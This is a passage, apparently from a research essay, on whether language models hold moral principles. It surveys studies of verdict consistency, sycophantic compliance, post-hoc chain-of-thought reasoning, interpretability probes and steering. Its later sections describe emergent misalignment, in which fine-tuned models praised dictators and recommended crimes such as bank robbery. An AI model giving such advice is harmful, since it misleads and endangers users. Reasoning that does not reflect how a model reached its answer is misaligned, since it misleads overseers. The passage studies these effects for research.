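Trivial edits changed verdicts no more often than asking again did. Changing the point of view changed many more, which is partly defensible because a sensible judge may trust people less when they describe their own quarrels. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's, although their position has no bearing on who was at fault. The last row is less alarming than it looks because many of those replies gave no verdict, and two people who sorted a sample of them into the five categories agreed on only 66%.

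In one post, a man said he had asked his girlfriend whether she was sure she wanted caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of his original question, three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

The changes were concentrated in cases like this one. Rewriting changed 54% of the "no one at fault" verdicts but only 8.9% of those that blamed the other party. Someone with perfectly stable weights could show the same pattern. Suppose Ines calls any act that scores above 0 wrong, and noise shifts her scores by up to two points. Her verdict on breaking a promise with the other person's consent, which scores 1, will waver, but her verdict on injuring someone in her care, which scores 10, never will. Unstable verdicts on close cases may therefore be performance errors by someone who is competent,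 like a tired speaker's slips.

An experimenter could separate the two by asking for scores instead of categories. If telling the story in the third person lowers every score by about two points, the weights are intact and a bias has been added. If it lowers the scores for some lies and raises them for others, it is harder to maintain that the model has one principle about lying. Such biases are hard to measure. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates several sources of a model's leaning towards "yes" or "no", but warns that the size of its main effect, found in GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning switched off, depends on how the experimenter rewords the question.

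### Contradictions within one moral outlook

Nokhiz and colleagues looked for outright contradictions. They wrote four scenarios and, for each, three questions in the language of duty, three in the language of consequences and three in the language of virtue. Three fairly small open models (Mistral-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B) answered all 36 questions. The researchers used another model to help translate the 108 answers into logical formulas about what is obligatory or permissible, then compared the three answers each model gave about the same scenario in the same moral language.

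The study's tables add up to 19 conflicting pairs of answers out of 108, or about 18%. The rate reached 78% in one scenario worded in terms of duty, where seven of nine pairs conflicted.

Even that may be too high, because the three questions were not equivalent. In the scenario with the 78% rate, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. In one question, the researchers described this lie as a violation of a universal duty and asked if it was morally correct. In another, they asked about telling her the truth, which they described as rigid adherence to a rule. Llama replied both times that the lie could be compassionate and that the answer depended on the circumstances. The researchers counted these replies as conflicting because one made rightness depend on motives and consequences, and the other on weighing honesty against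 harm. Ines could say both without contradicting herself. The study provides stronger evidence that models' explanations vary with the wording than that their verdicts do.

### Ranking seven kinds of wrong

If Ines decides which of two acts is worse by comparing their scores, her choices will be transitive, meaning that if she finds cheating worse than disloyalty and disloyalty worse than sacrilege, she can't find sacrilege worse than cheating. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for transitivity: GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama 4 Maverick.

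Each question gave two one-sentence descriptions of wrongs and asked which was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven values: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, care for people's bodies and care for their feelings. The descriptions came in six sets of seven, ranging from most to least severe. Each set made 21 pairs, for a total of 126. Every model judged each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices. The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to "1" and to "2" as its next word, rather than collecting repeated answers.

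They applied three standards:

- **One ranking, loosely followed.** For every pair, the model must give the higher-ranked wrong a probability of at least 1/2. This held in 36 of the 60 sets.
- **One ranking, firmly followed.** The probability must be at least 9/10. This held in eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2.
- **A mixture of rankings.** The model may use different rankings on different occasions. This held in 13 sets.

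The third standard can fail where the first succeeds. Suppose a model always picks A over B and always picks B over C. Every ranking it could be using then puts A above C, so it should always pick A over C as well. If it does so only half the time, no mixture of rankings fits. In general, for any three wrongs, the probability of picking A over B plus that of picking B over C, minus that of picking A over C, can't be more than 1. Here it is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. (With seven wrongs, a mixture has to meet further conditions too.)

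Wasson and colleagues describe the structure they found as partial and unstable, but it is far from random. There are 2,097,152 ways to choose a winner in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking, so a model choosing each winner at random would pass the first standard about once in 416 sets.

The order of presentation is a more serious problem. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the two sentences in each pair produced a different ranking or a different failure. With the fourth set of sentences, Grok put physical harm first in one order and second to last in the other. A bias towards one position can produce a ranking by itself. If the seven sentences always appeared in the same sequence, a model that always picked the first sentence in each pair would give transitive answers, and its ranking would reverse when the order was swapped.

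When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But the averaged rankings matched none of the rankings from single sets, so the researchers call them an artifact. That seems right about averaging over six sets of different sentences. Averaging over the two orders is easier to defend, since it is the usual way to cancel a bias towards one position. If the averaged ranking reflects a model's competence, it should predict the model's choices on a seventh set of sentences.

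If a model fails these tests, that is evidence that it doesn't compare fixed scores, at least when it answers without reasoning first. All five models ran with reasoning switched off. Passing the tests would not show that a model has principles, because each value had only one sentence in each set. A model could pass perfectly by storing a separate score for each of the 42 sentences.

### Pressure in both directions

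A good judge should change her mind more readily when she is wrong than when she is right. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested for this in nine models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama and Qwen families. The experiment used 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark whose creators had labelled the right answers. A note before the question claimed, without giving a reason, that experts or most respondents favoured one option. The experiment produced 972,000 responses. The table gives the averages for the most strongly worded notes.

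| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before any pressure | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Right answers abandoned under misleading pressure | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Rate of correction divided by rate of abandonment (average of the nine models' ratios) | 1.58 | 1.04 |

The first row largely undermines Kim and Flanigan's conclusion that moral compliance is "direction-blind". With two options, 50.3% is about what guessing would give. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, the answers that count as right are a random half, and we shouldn't expect the model to defend them more firmly than the others. The experiment was therefore very unlikely to find selective resistance, even in a model with firm principles of its own.

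They reply that the pattern persists on questions where at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer. But their counts show that the models matched the labels only about half the time on those questions too. The models may share a moral outlook that the labels miss, or a habit such as favouring the first option. The results still show that a bare appeal to authority or popularity often changes a moral verdict, though how often varies greatly between models. Under misleading pressure, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2% of its right moral answers, and GPT-4o only 13.1%.

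Pressure could be more useful as a test of revision. An experimenter could check whether a note defending one lie also makes the model judge other lies in the same conversation less harshly. Counting changes in single answers can't show this effect.

### Endorsing a value and acting on it

Another way to look for an operative principle is to compare what a model endorses in general with what it chooses in particular cases. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for ten models and 47 people in *Knowing But Not Doing*. Both groups first completed a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security, benevolence and self-direction. They then chose what to do in situations from Reddit posts, where each of four options expressed a different value. The models' test had 3,000 situations and 15,000 questions, and each person answered about 110 questions.

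For each model, the researchers correlated its ten questionnaire scores with how often it chose each value. The average correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. Both are weak, but with only ten values, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so 0.32 and 0.41 are hard to tell apart from each other or from zero.

Ignorance of the values is unlikely to explain the mismatch. When the researchers named a value and asked which option best expressed it, the four models were right 88.7% of the time. The mismatch also need not be a failure to live up to a principle. Someone can sincerely rank benevolence above security and still tell a stranger to keep his savings, because more security than benevolence is at stake in the stranger's situation. A contributory principle predicts how a choice should change when a case has more of some feature,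 and an overall count of choices doesn't measure that change.

Other studies support the same conclusion. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes earlier work that found a systematic gap between models' stated principles and their judgments. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites newer work that found a gap between stated positions and decisions. Such gaps are evidence that the stated principle doesn't guide the model's judgments or decisions, but they don't show whether an unstated one does.

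### Whether the stated reasoning produces the verdict

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not reveal the principle behind the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the answer is fixed before the chain begins. Some of the evidence comes from experiments that replaced a model's reasoning with an incorrect version and sometimes got the same answer. In those cases, the written reasoning probably didn't produce the answer.

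*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about models' moral explanations. It grades them on Kohlberg's scale of moral development, whose highest stages appeal to principles rather than approval or authority. The explanations are very uniform in appealing to principles, and the study suggests that this may be a style models acquire in training.

Still, the reasoning sometimes affects the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed more than a fifth of verdicts by asking for the explanation first. Kim and Flanigan found that asking for a sentence or two of reasoning raised the share of right moral answers that models abandoned under misleading pressure from 37.1% to 50.7%, and the share of wrong ones they corrected from 36.8% to 51.0%. They then had another model classify 500 chains of reasoning in which a model gave way to a misleading note. In the moral cases, 82% used the note's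 claim in the argument. In one, for example, the model reasoned that staying up late to help one's boss is acceptable because it is commonly accepted. In another 16%, the model argued for the right answer and then gave the wrong one, compared with 35% in the factual cases.

The reasoning in most of those moral chains may well have helped to cause the verdict. But the decisive premise came from the note, so the chain is poor evidence of a principle that the model would apply elsewhere. *MoReBench* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that written reasoning can be informative on hard problems where a model needs somewhere to keep intermediate steps. A case with six competing considerations may well be such a problem. An experimenter could check by editing only the principle in the chain, for example from "a lie is worse when the victim depends on you" to "a lie is no worse when the victim depends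 on you", and letting the model finish. If its verdicts consistently change to match the edit, the written principle at least partly produces them.

### Familiar cases

Consistent verdicts can also mislead, because the case may have been in the model's training data. People have discussed the runaway trolley online for decades, and a model that gives the usual answers to Denise's case and Frank's may be repeating them. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) avoids the classic dilemmas for this reason. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from early 2025 to reduce the overlap with training data. The sentences in the transitivity test come from a published set that includes severity ratings, so even a stable ranking could partly reflect memorization.

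*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) uses 640 trolley-problem vignettes that vary the age, gender, fitness and social status of the people involved and put one to five people in each group. This is a good way to study how models trade off different lives, but it isn't enough to show tacit knowledge of a moral principle, because "save the larger group" is a familiar answer whoever is in the group.

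Changing the setting affects models' answers more. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) retold the trolley problem as an airplane crash and found that most models it tested answered the two versions inconsistently. Zephyr, a model with seven billion parameters, scored 63.2 on the decision to divert the trolley and 84.3 on the equivalent decision about the plane. These models were very small, however, and may simply have misread the story.

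Ready-made vignettes also help a model in another way, because whoever wrote them has already picked out the features that matter. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) examines how much this affects assessments of a model's moral competence. Someone who can judge whether to lie to save a life when a vignette mentions nothing else may still overlook a lie in a ten-page tenancy file.

### Separating structure from a list by verdicts alone

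We need cases that can't be on any list to tell a structured judge from a list-like one by verdicts alone. One such case is set on an invented island where people claim a day's water from the well by tying a blue thread to their door. Cutting the thread leaves a household without water, and no model can have been trained on a verdict about doing so.

An experimenter first asks a model for scores on lying and on taking property in each of the five circumstances from Ines's grid, then asks about cutting a thread for a small gain. She asks each question in a separate conversation so that the model can't work out one score from another, and she averages the scores over several wordings and both orders of any options.

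Suppose the model scores the ordinary cases as Ines does and gives 8 to cutting a thread for a small gain. If it adds weights, the weight for thread-cutting must be 7. It should then score thread-cutting 5 when the other person consents, 6 when it spares someone's feelings, 10 when the victim is in the wrongdoer's care and −2 when it saves a life. A model that copies its verdicts from the most similar familiar act might instead use the scores for taking property in these four cases, which are 3, 4, 8 and −4. If it added 2 to each of those scores, it would be doing what Ines does. If the model's scores matched the predicted sums for a dozen invented acts, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

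The second half of the test examines how the model revises its verdicts. The experimenter argues that one particular lie was worse than the model had judged, then asks it about other lies and other wrongs. The argument does not mention lies in general, because if the model were told to treat all lies as worse, a change in its verdicts would show only that it can follow instructions.

No published study appears to have run this whole test. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) comes closest to running the first half. It measures how ten frontier models judge 229 single acts and how they judge people in 160 controlled descriptions that each combine two of those acts. It converts the judgments into Elo ratings, a system used in chess to score players from their wins and losses.

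The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of the people. But when two people's acts had nearly the same total, the more extreme act counted for more than its share, by about 35 points. On the usual chess scale, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of the time. The models therefore fall between Ines, who adds both weights, and Tomas, who uses only the heavier one.

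When one model rated a person higher or lower than the sum predicted, the others tended to do the same, so the remaining variation wasn't just noise. Some pairs of acts may change each other's meaning, as when someone steals money and then gives it away. The models may also have learned the same associations from similar training text.

This is good evidence that the models don't rely on a list of verdicts on whole people, because they are unlikely to have memorised so many particular combinations. But it is not evidence that they have a principle about lying, because a model could have 229 unrelated entries for the acts and one rule for combining them into verdicts on people. An experimenter could check for this by running the revision test on related acts from the same set.

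## What happens inside language models when they judge, and when they are retrained

If a model's scores for a dozen invented acts matched the predicted sums, an experimenter would have good reason to think that the model adds weights. She still wouldn't know which internal states encode the weights, or whether the same state affects every verdict on lying. To find out, researchers look inside models for such states, or retrain the models and see which verdicts and habits change together.

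### Reading a state and changing it

An attention head is one of the parallel parts of a transformer's attention layer. In the prompt "Mocking a crying child is morally", a head might carry information about "mocking" to the last word, where the model predicts what comes next.

A probe is a small classifier that an investigator trains on a model's internal activations to see what she can read from them. If it can tell sentences about loyalty from neutral ones, the activations contain information that separates the two.

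A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates the numbers a model computes internally as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very long list. Investigators infer what a feature responds to from the texts that activate it.

In activation patching, an investigator copies one part of a model's internal state from one run into another. If the output changes, that part helps cause the output. Causal abstraction uses swaps of this kind to test a whole theory of the model.

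Finding information in a model does not show that the model uses it. Suppose the adding network for Ines's 25 cases had an extra unit that turned on for every lie but had no connection to the output. A probe could read "lying" from this unit with perfect accuracy, yet removing the unit would change none of the scores.

### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) searched for the parts that produce moral verdicts in 14 models whose weights anyone can download, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the models with minimal pairs, in which two phrases differ by only a few words and one describes something better than the other does.

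| Kind of pair | Better version | Worse version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child at the playground | Mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Another norm, such as manners or prudence | Greeting a party's host on arrival | Avoiding a party's host on arrival | 107 |
| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of steady rain | The harvest after a season of severe drought | 40 |

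Five people who didn't know the purpose of the pairs rated them, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. Each phrase ended in "is morally" or just "is". The researchers added up the probabilities the model gave to 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracted those of 14 disapproving ones.

They had already used other moral pairs to choose the ten heads in each model that seemed to matter most for moral answers. For each new pair, they copied the output of one head at a time from the better version into the worse one and measured how far the score moved. They then calculated the ten heads' share of the total movement across all heads. If these heads specialised in morality, their share should have been larger for moral pairs than for pairs about manners or prudence. The average ratio of the moral share to the non-moral share was 1.00 with the word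 "morally" and 0.90 without it.

The models' preference for the better version depended partly on these heads. Removing their contribution reduced that preference by roughly a fifth to a quarter, and the effect was at least as large for other norms as for moral ones. On 400 short moral scenarios by other researchers, it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

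The heads are therefore good candidates for a causal common factor, but not for a moral principle. When the word "morally" was left out, they carried the same share for phrases about winning or losing a raffle, which involve no conduct to judge. They are more like whatever turns Ines's weights into a score than like her weight for lying. A model might still have a state for lying that feeds into these heads. Liga and colleagues compared moral pairs as a group with other pairs, so their test would not have found a state that contributed to verdicts on lies but not to verdicts on theft.

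The autoencoder features that had seemed to represent moral concepts responded mostly to the word "morally". They were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for phrases about cruelty, and nearly inactive when "morally" was missing. An investigator who had compared only moral sentences ending in "morally" with neutral sentences ending in other words would have mistaken these features for moral concepts.

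A third result is that removing a few hundred neurons in four Llama models weakened moral verdicts by 5% to 9% and left other verdicts nearly unchanged. The researchers then tried pairs that contrast driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, which is mainly a moral matter, with driving off without fastening your own, which is mainly a matter of prudence. Removing the neurons weakened both verdicts about equally, so the neurons seem to respond to the kind of situation the cases share rather than to the moral standard.

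### Six probes and their directions

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgment to several distinct concerns. The six in this study were care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson studied OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters and, for each concern, trained a probe to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 matched neutral ones.

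In the smallest model, every probe sorted all 16 of its test sentences correctly in at least one layer, but a probe that was right only 80% of the time could occasionally do as well by luck. The relations between the probes are more informative. Each probe defines a direction in the space of the model's internal values, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine was 0.26 between the six moral directions and 0.013 between six directions found in the same way for other features of sentences, such as tense and grammaticality.

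So the model represents the six concerns differently, but the representations have something in common. The common element may be emotional rather than moral, since sentences about betrayal and cruelty tend to be more emotional than their neutral counterparts. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this possibility and suggests repeating the test with emotional sentences that have no moral content.

The study also included 300 dilemmas, each setting two concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the 15 pairs of concerns and measured how much of the probe's direction the two separate concerns could account for. At the best layers the average was about 12%, compared with 4% for two concerns that weren't in the dilemma. The two relevant concerns contributed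 about equally.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension and not a judgment it has already reached. The equal contributions are consistent with the model representing the tension, but they don't establish that it hasn't reached a judgment. The probes were trained to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they would detect what the dilemmas were about whether or not the model had also reached a judgment. Some of the remaining 88% probably reflects style, because the dilemmas were little stories and the sentences about single concerns were plain statements.

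These probes detect a shared topic, which doesn't require a moral judgement. A clerk could sort the co-operative's files into lies, thefts and insults without having an opinion about them. Reblitz-Richardson removed and added some of the directions in the larger model, which affected its continuations, but did not compare the effects with those of random directions.

### Moral concerns from layer to layer

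Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied five of these concerns (all but liberty) in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To find a direction for loyalty, for example, they averaged the model's internal state at each layer over about 200 short scenarios about loyalty, then subtracted its average over other scenarios. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about loyalty lay further along that direction than other posts.

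They found some separation for every concern in all seven models that had only learned to predict text, though it was slight in the weakest cases. Later training as an assistant strengthened the separation in some models and weakened it in others. The features that best matched these directions were concentrated in the middle layers of two Llama models, but in one Qwen model the match was closest in the early and late layers.

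Yu and colleagues also changed the states they had found, which a probe does not do. They added a direction to a model's internal state while the model answered a questionnaire about moral attitudes. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, answers about that concern rose or fell almost in proportion to how much of the direction they added or subtracted. Adding the combined directions of ten autoencoder features usually had a larger effect.

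This is evidence of a cause, not just of readable information. But the questionnaire measured what models endorse in general, which is a poor guide to what they choose in particular cases, and steering also shifted their answers about politics and personal values. The study found a shared topic with causal influence on attitudes. To establish a causal common factor for verdicts, the researchers could steer a model towards loyalty and ask it to score 50 different betrayals and 50 thefts. If it judged all the betrayals more harshly and the thefts as before, its state for loyalty would be functioning as a principle.

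### When a narrow lesson spreads

Retraining is a more natural test of how judgments are connected, because it resembles the way a person learns or changes her mind. In fine-tuning, developers give a trained model further training on a small set of examples. As with Syst and List, this should change little beyond those examples if the model works from a list, and much more if one state underlies many of its judgments and actions.

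Betley and colleagues (2025) came across what is now called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

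Wrong advice on other subjects had the same effect as the code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice, each on one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. Each version became broadly misaligned, while versions trained on correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank.

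Lessons about brake fluid don't mention bank robbery, so something must connect the two, but the connection is looser than a single weight in Ines's grid. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and the test questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether such spread is surprising, given that the original model may represent examples as similar even when people see no connection.

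### A principle or a character

The shared cause could be a principle, such as that harm to other people doesn't matter, or it could be a character. A language model learns from text by many kinds of people, and fine-tuning on bad advice might make it write as a malicious person would.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen in the misaligned models and tested which of these changed the models' behavior. The feature with the largest effect was one they interpreted as a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions reduced their misalignment. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that they had rewarded for wrong answers.

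Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found features with similar effects in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening a single feature could make as many as 62% of a model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared training on answers written in the voice of an evil character with training on wrong advice written in no particular character. The evil answers misaligned both models they tested, while the wrong advice had almost no effect. This favours the character explanation, but the evil answers were also more openly malicious, which could equally have taught the models a principle. It is unclear why wrong advice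 had so little effect here when it had a large effect on GPT-4o.

Nadaf tried to separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of what they say. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read each response twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once with the same speaker described as cautious. Because the response didn't change, any difference in the model's internal state had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences were similar for medicine, finance, sports and code.

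Nadaf then removed the directions that captured this difference while fine-tuning the model on harmful data. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model that had never been trained on the harmful data caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers.

These results are the best evidence for a common cause, since they cover both loss and addition. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. This could happen because one state produces both the bad advice and the wider misconduct, or because the removal kept the model from learning much from the data. All the measurements come from a single model.

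*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while preserving the answers it gives when playing various characters. If the assistant still became malicious, this damage wouldn't be necessary for misalignment.

The character explanation fits the evidence better than a single moral principle does. Some of the features that fine-tuning strengthened in Vetter and colleagues' models were for sarcasm, which is hard to derive from any view about harm. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code. A model could return to its usual character after so few examples, but it seems less likely that it could relearn many separate principles from them,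 especially as they didn't have to be about ethics.

However, most of these experiments tested conduct rather than moral verdicts. A villain in a novel may know that robbery is wrong. Similarly, a model that recommends robbing a bank might still score robbery as Ines would, just as Huck protected Jim while judging it wrong to do so. An experimenter could find out by giving the model Ines's 25 cases before and after fine-tuning. If the scores stayed the same, the fine-tuning would have changed the model's character but not its principles. If all the scores fell, whatever the fine-tuning changed would affect the model's verdicts too, but it would be too general to count as a principle about lying. To count as one, it would have to change the scores for lies together without changing the scores for humiliation.

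### Training on reasons and training on examples

As a control, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user explained that the code was for a security course. The wider misalignment largely disappeared. What a model learns from an example can therefore depend on the purpose stated with it.

That result may not hold for every model. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version. Models can also generalize broadly from training that includes no stated reasons. Wang and colleagues trained some models only by rewarding wrong answers, where the reward was just a number, and many of these models became broadly misaligned too.

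A direct comparison would need training data like Ines's verdicts, because a stated purpose is not a moral principle. Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes one copy of a model on 500 of Ines's scores for lies, and a second copy on the same scores, each with the reason "a lie is worse when the victim depends on the liar". By chance, nearly all the dependent victims in the 500 cases are hospital patients. The scores therefore fit both a principle about dependence and one about hospitals, and only the second copy's training data specifies which one to learn.

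The experimenter then asks both copies about a son who lies to the frail father he looks after at home, and about a salesman who lies to a surgeon in a hospital corridor. If the reason has shaped the second copy's verdicts, that copy should judge the son more harshly than usual, but the salesman no more harshly. The first copy might do the opposite.

The second copy might have learned only to recite the reason, so the experimenter should ask for a score with no explanation. She should also train a third copy with irrelevant sentences of the same length, in case any extra text would have helped. To test revision, she could then train the second copy on statements that dependence makes no difference, without any cases. If its scores for lies to patients, children and frail fathers all fell, the principle it had learned to state and the verdicts it gave would share a cause.

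### What a model is ready to put into words

A model may have a principle that shapes its verdicts and still be unable to report it. Distinguishing such principles from those it can report requires a way to tell which of its internal states it can put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) proposed one in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how an internal state affects a model's later output, averaged over many contexts. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that this identifies the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize".

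Gurnee and colleagues report that models can use these representations flexibly. When "France" is active in this way, for example, Anthropic's model Claude can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked such representations, Claude still conversed normally and used correct grammar, but it lost more complex abilities. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the difference to that between a person's deliberate plans and the unnoticed adjustments that keep her upright.

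This is close to Evans's distinction between beliefs and tacit states. A model can use its representation of France for many purposes, as a person can use a belief about poison. Whatever keeps the model's grammar correct serves only one purpose, like the rat's aversion. The parallel doesn't require a model to be conscious. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) takes up the question of consciousness.

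Liga and colleagues applied the lens to moral judgment in eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. Their prompts ended in "is", without the word "morally", and did not ask what kind of matter each phrase described. The lens showed that moral phrases still brought words such as "ethics" closer to being output than phrases about manners or prudence did.

This readiness made little difference to the models' verdicts. When the researchers removed the direction for moral words, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models. Removing the ten evaluation heads on the same kind of prompt reduced that preference by a median of 18% across all 14 models. Much of what produces a verdict therefore appears to lie outside the direction for moral words.

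Calling the rest tacit knowledge of a principle would be premature, because the researchers looked for words that name a whole area of morality, and a principle is more specific. Suppose a model judges a carer's lie more harshly than a stranger's. An investigator could check whether words such as "depends" or "vulnerable" become ready for output while the model reads about the carer, and then remove them. If the two lies then got the same score, the model's distinction would depend on something it could put into words. If the carer's lie still got a harsher score, the cause would probably be tacit. Even if the scores became equal, being ready to output "vulnerable" is much less than being able to state the principle.

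### Small models and partial rules

Most studies of moral representations use small open models, because researchers outside the companies that build the strongest models can't inspect their weights. Liga and colleagues found that these representations were organised in much the same way in models from 1 to 14 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect the same in larger ones. But they tested only short phrases, and they had even the models trained as assistants complete plain text rather than answer in a conversation. A model reasoning through a ten-page tenancy file may use quite different internal states.

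The autoencoders that Liga and colleagues used described whole prompts fairly well but captured little of what changed between "comforting" and "mocking". If researchers find no feature for a principle, the autoencoder may have missed it.

There may also be no single state to find, even in a model whose answers are always right. Evidence from arithmetic suggests that language models can get sums right by combining many partial heuristics, without one general rule for addition. Suppose a model has to add 47 and 38. One group of units responds to the rough size of the numbers and makes answers in the eighties more likely. Another responds to the last digits, 7 and 8, and makes answers that end in 5 more likely. Neither group can add, but together they give 85.

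A model could match all of Ines's scores for lies in a similar way. One heuristic might respond to patients and nurses, another to payments and a third to children. Each would affect many verdicts, so the model would not be working from a list. But nothing in it would correspond to the principle that lying counts against an act. If an experimenter fine-tuned it to judge lies to patients less harshly, its scores for lies about money would stay the same, and it might also become more lenient towards a nurse who steals.
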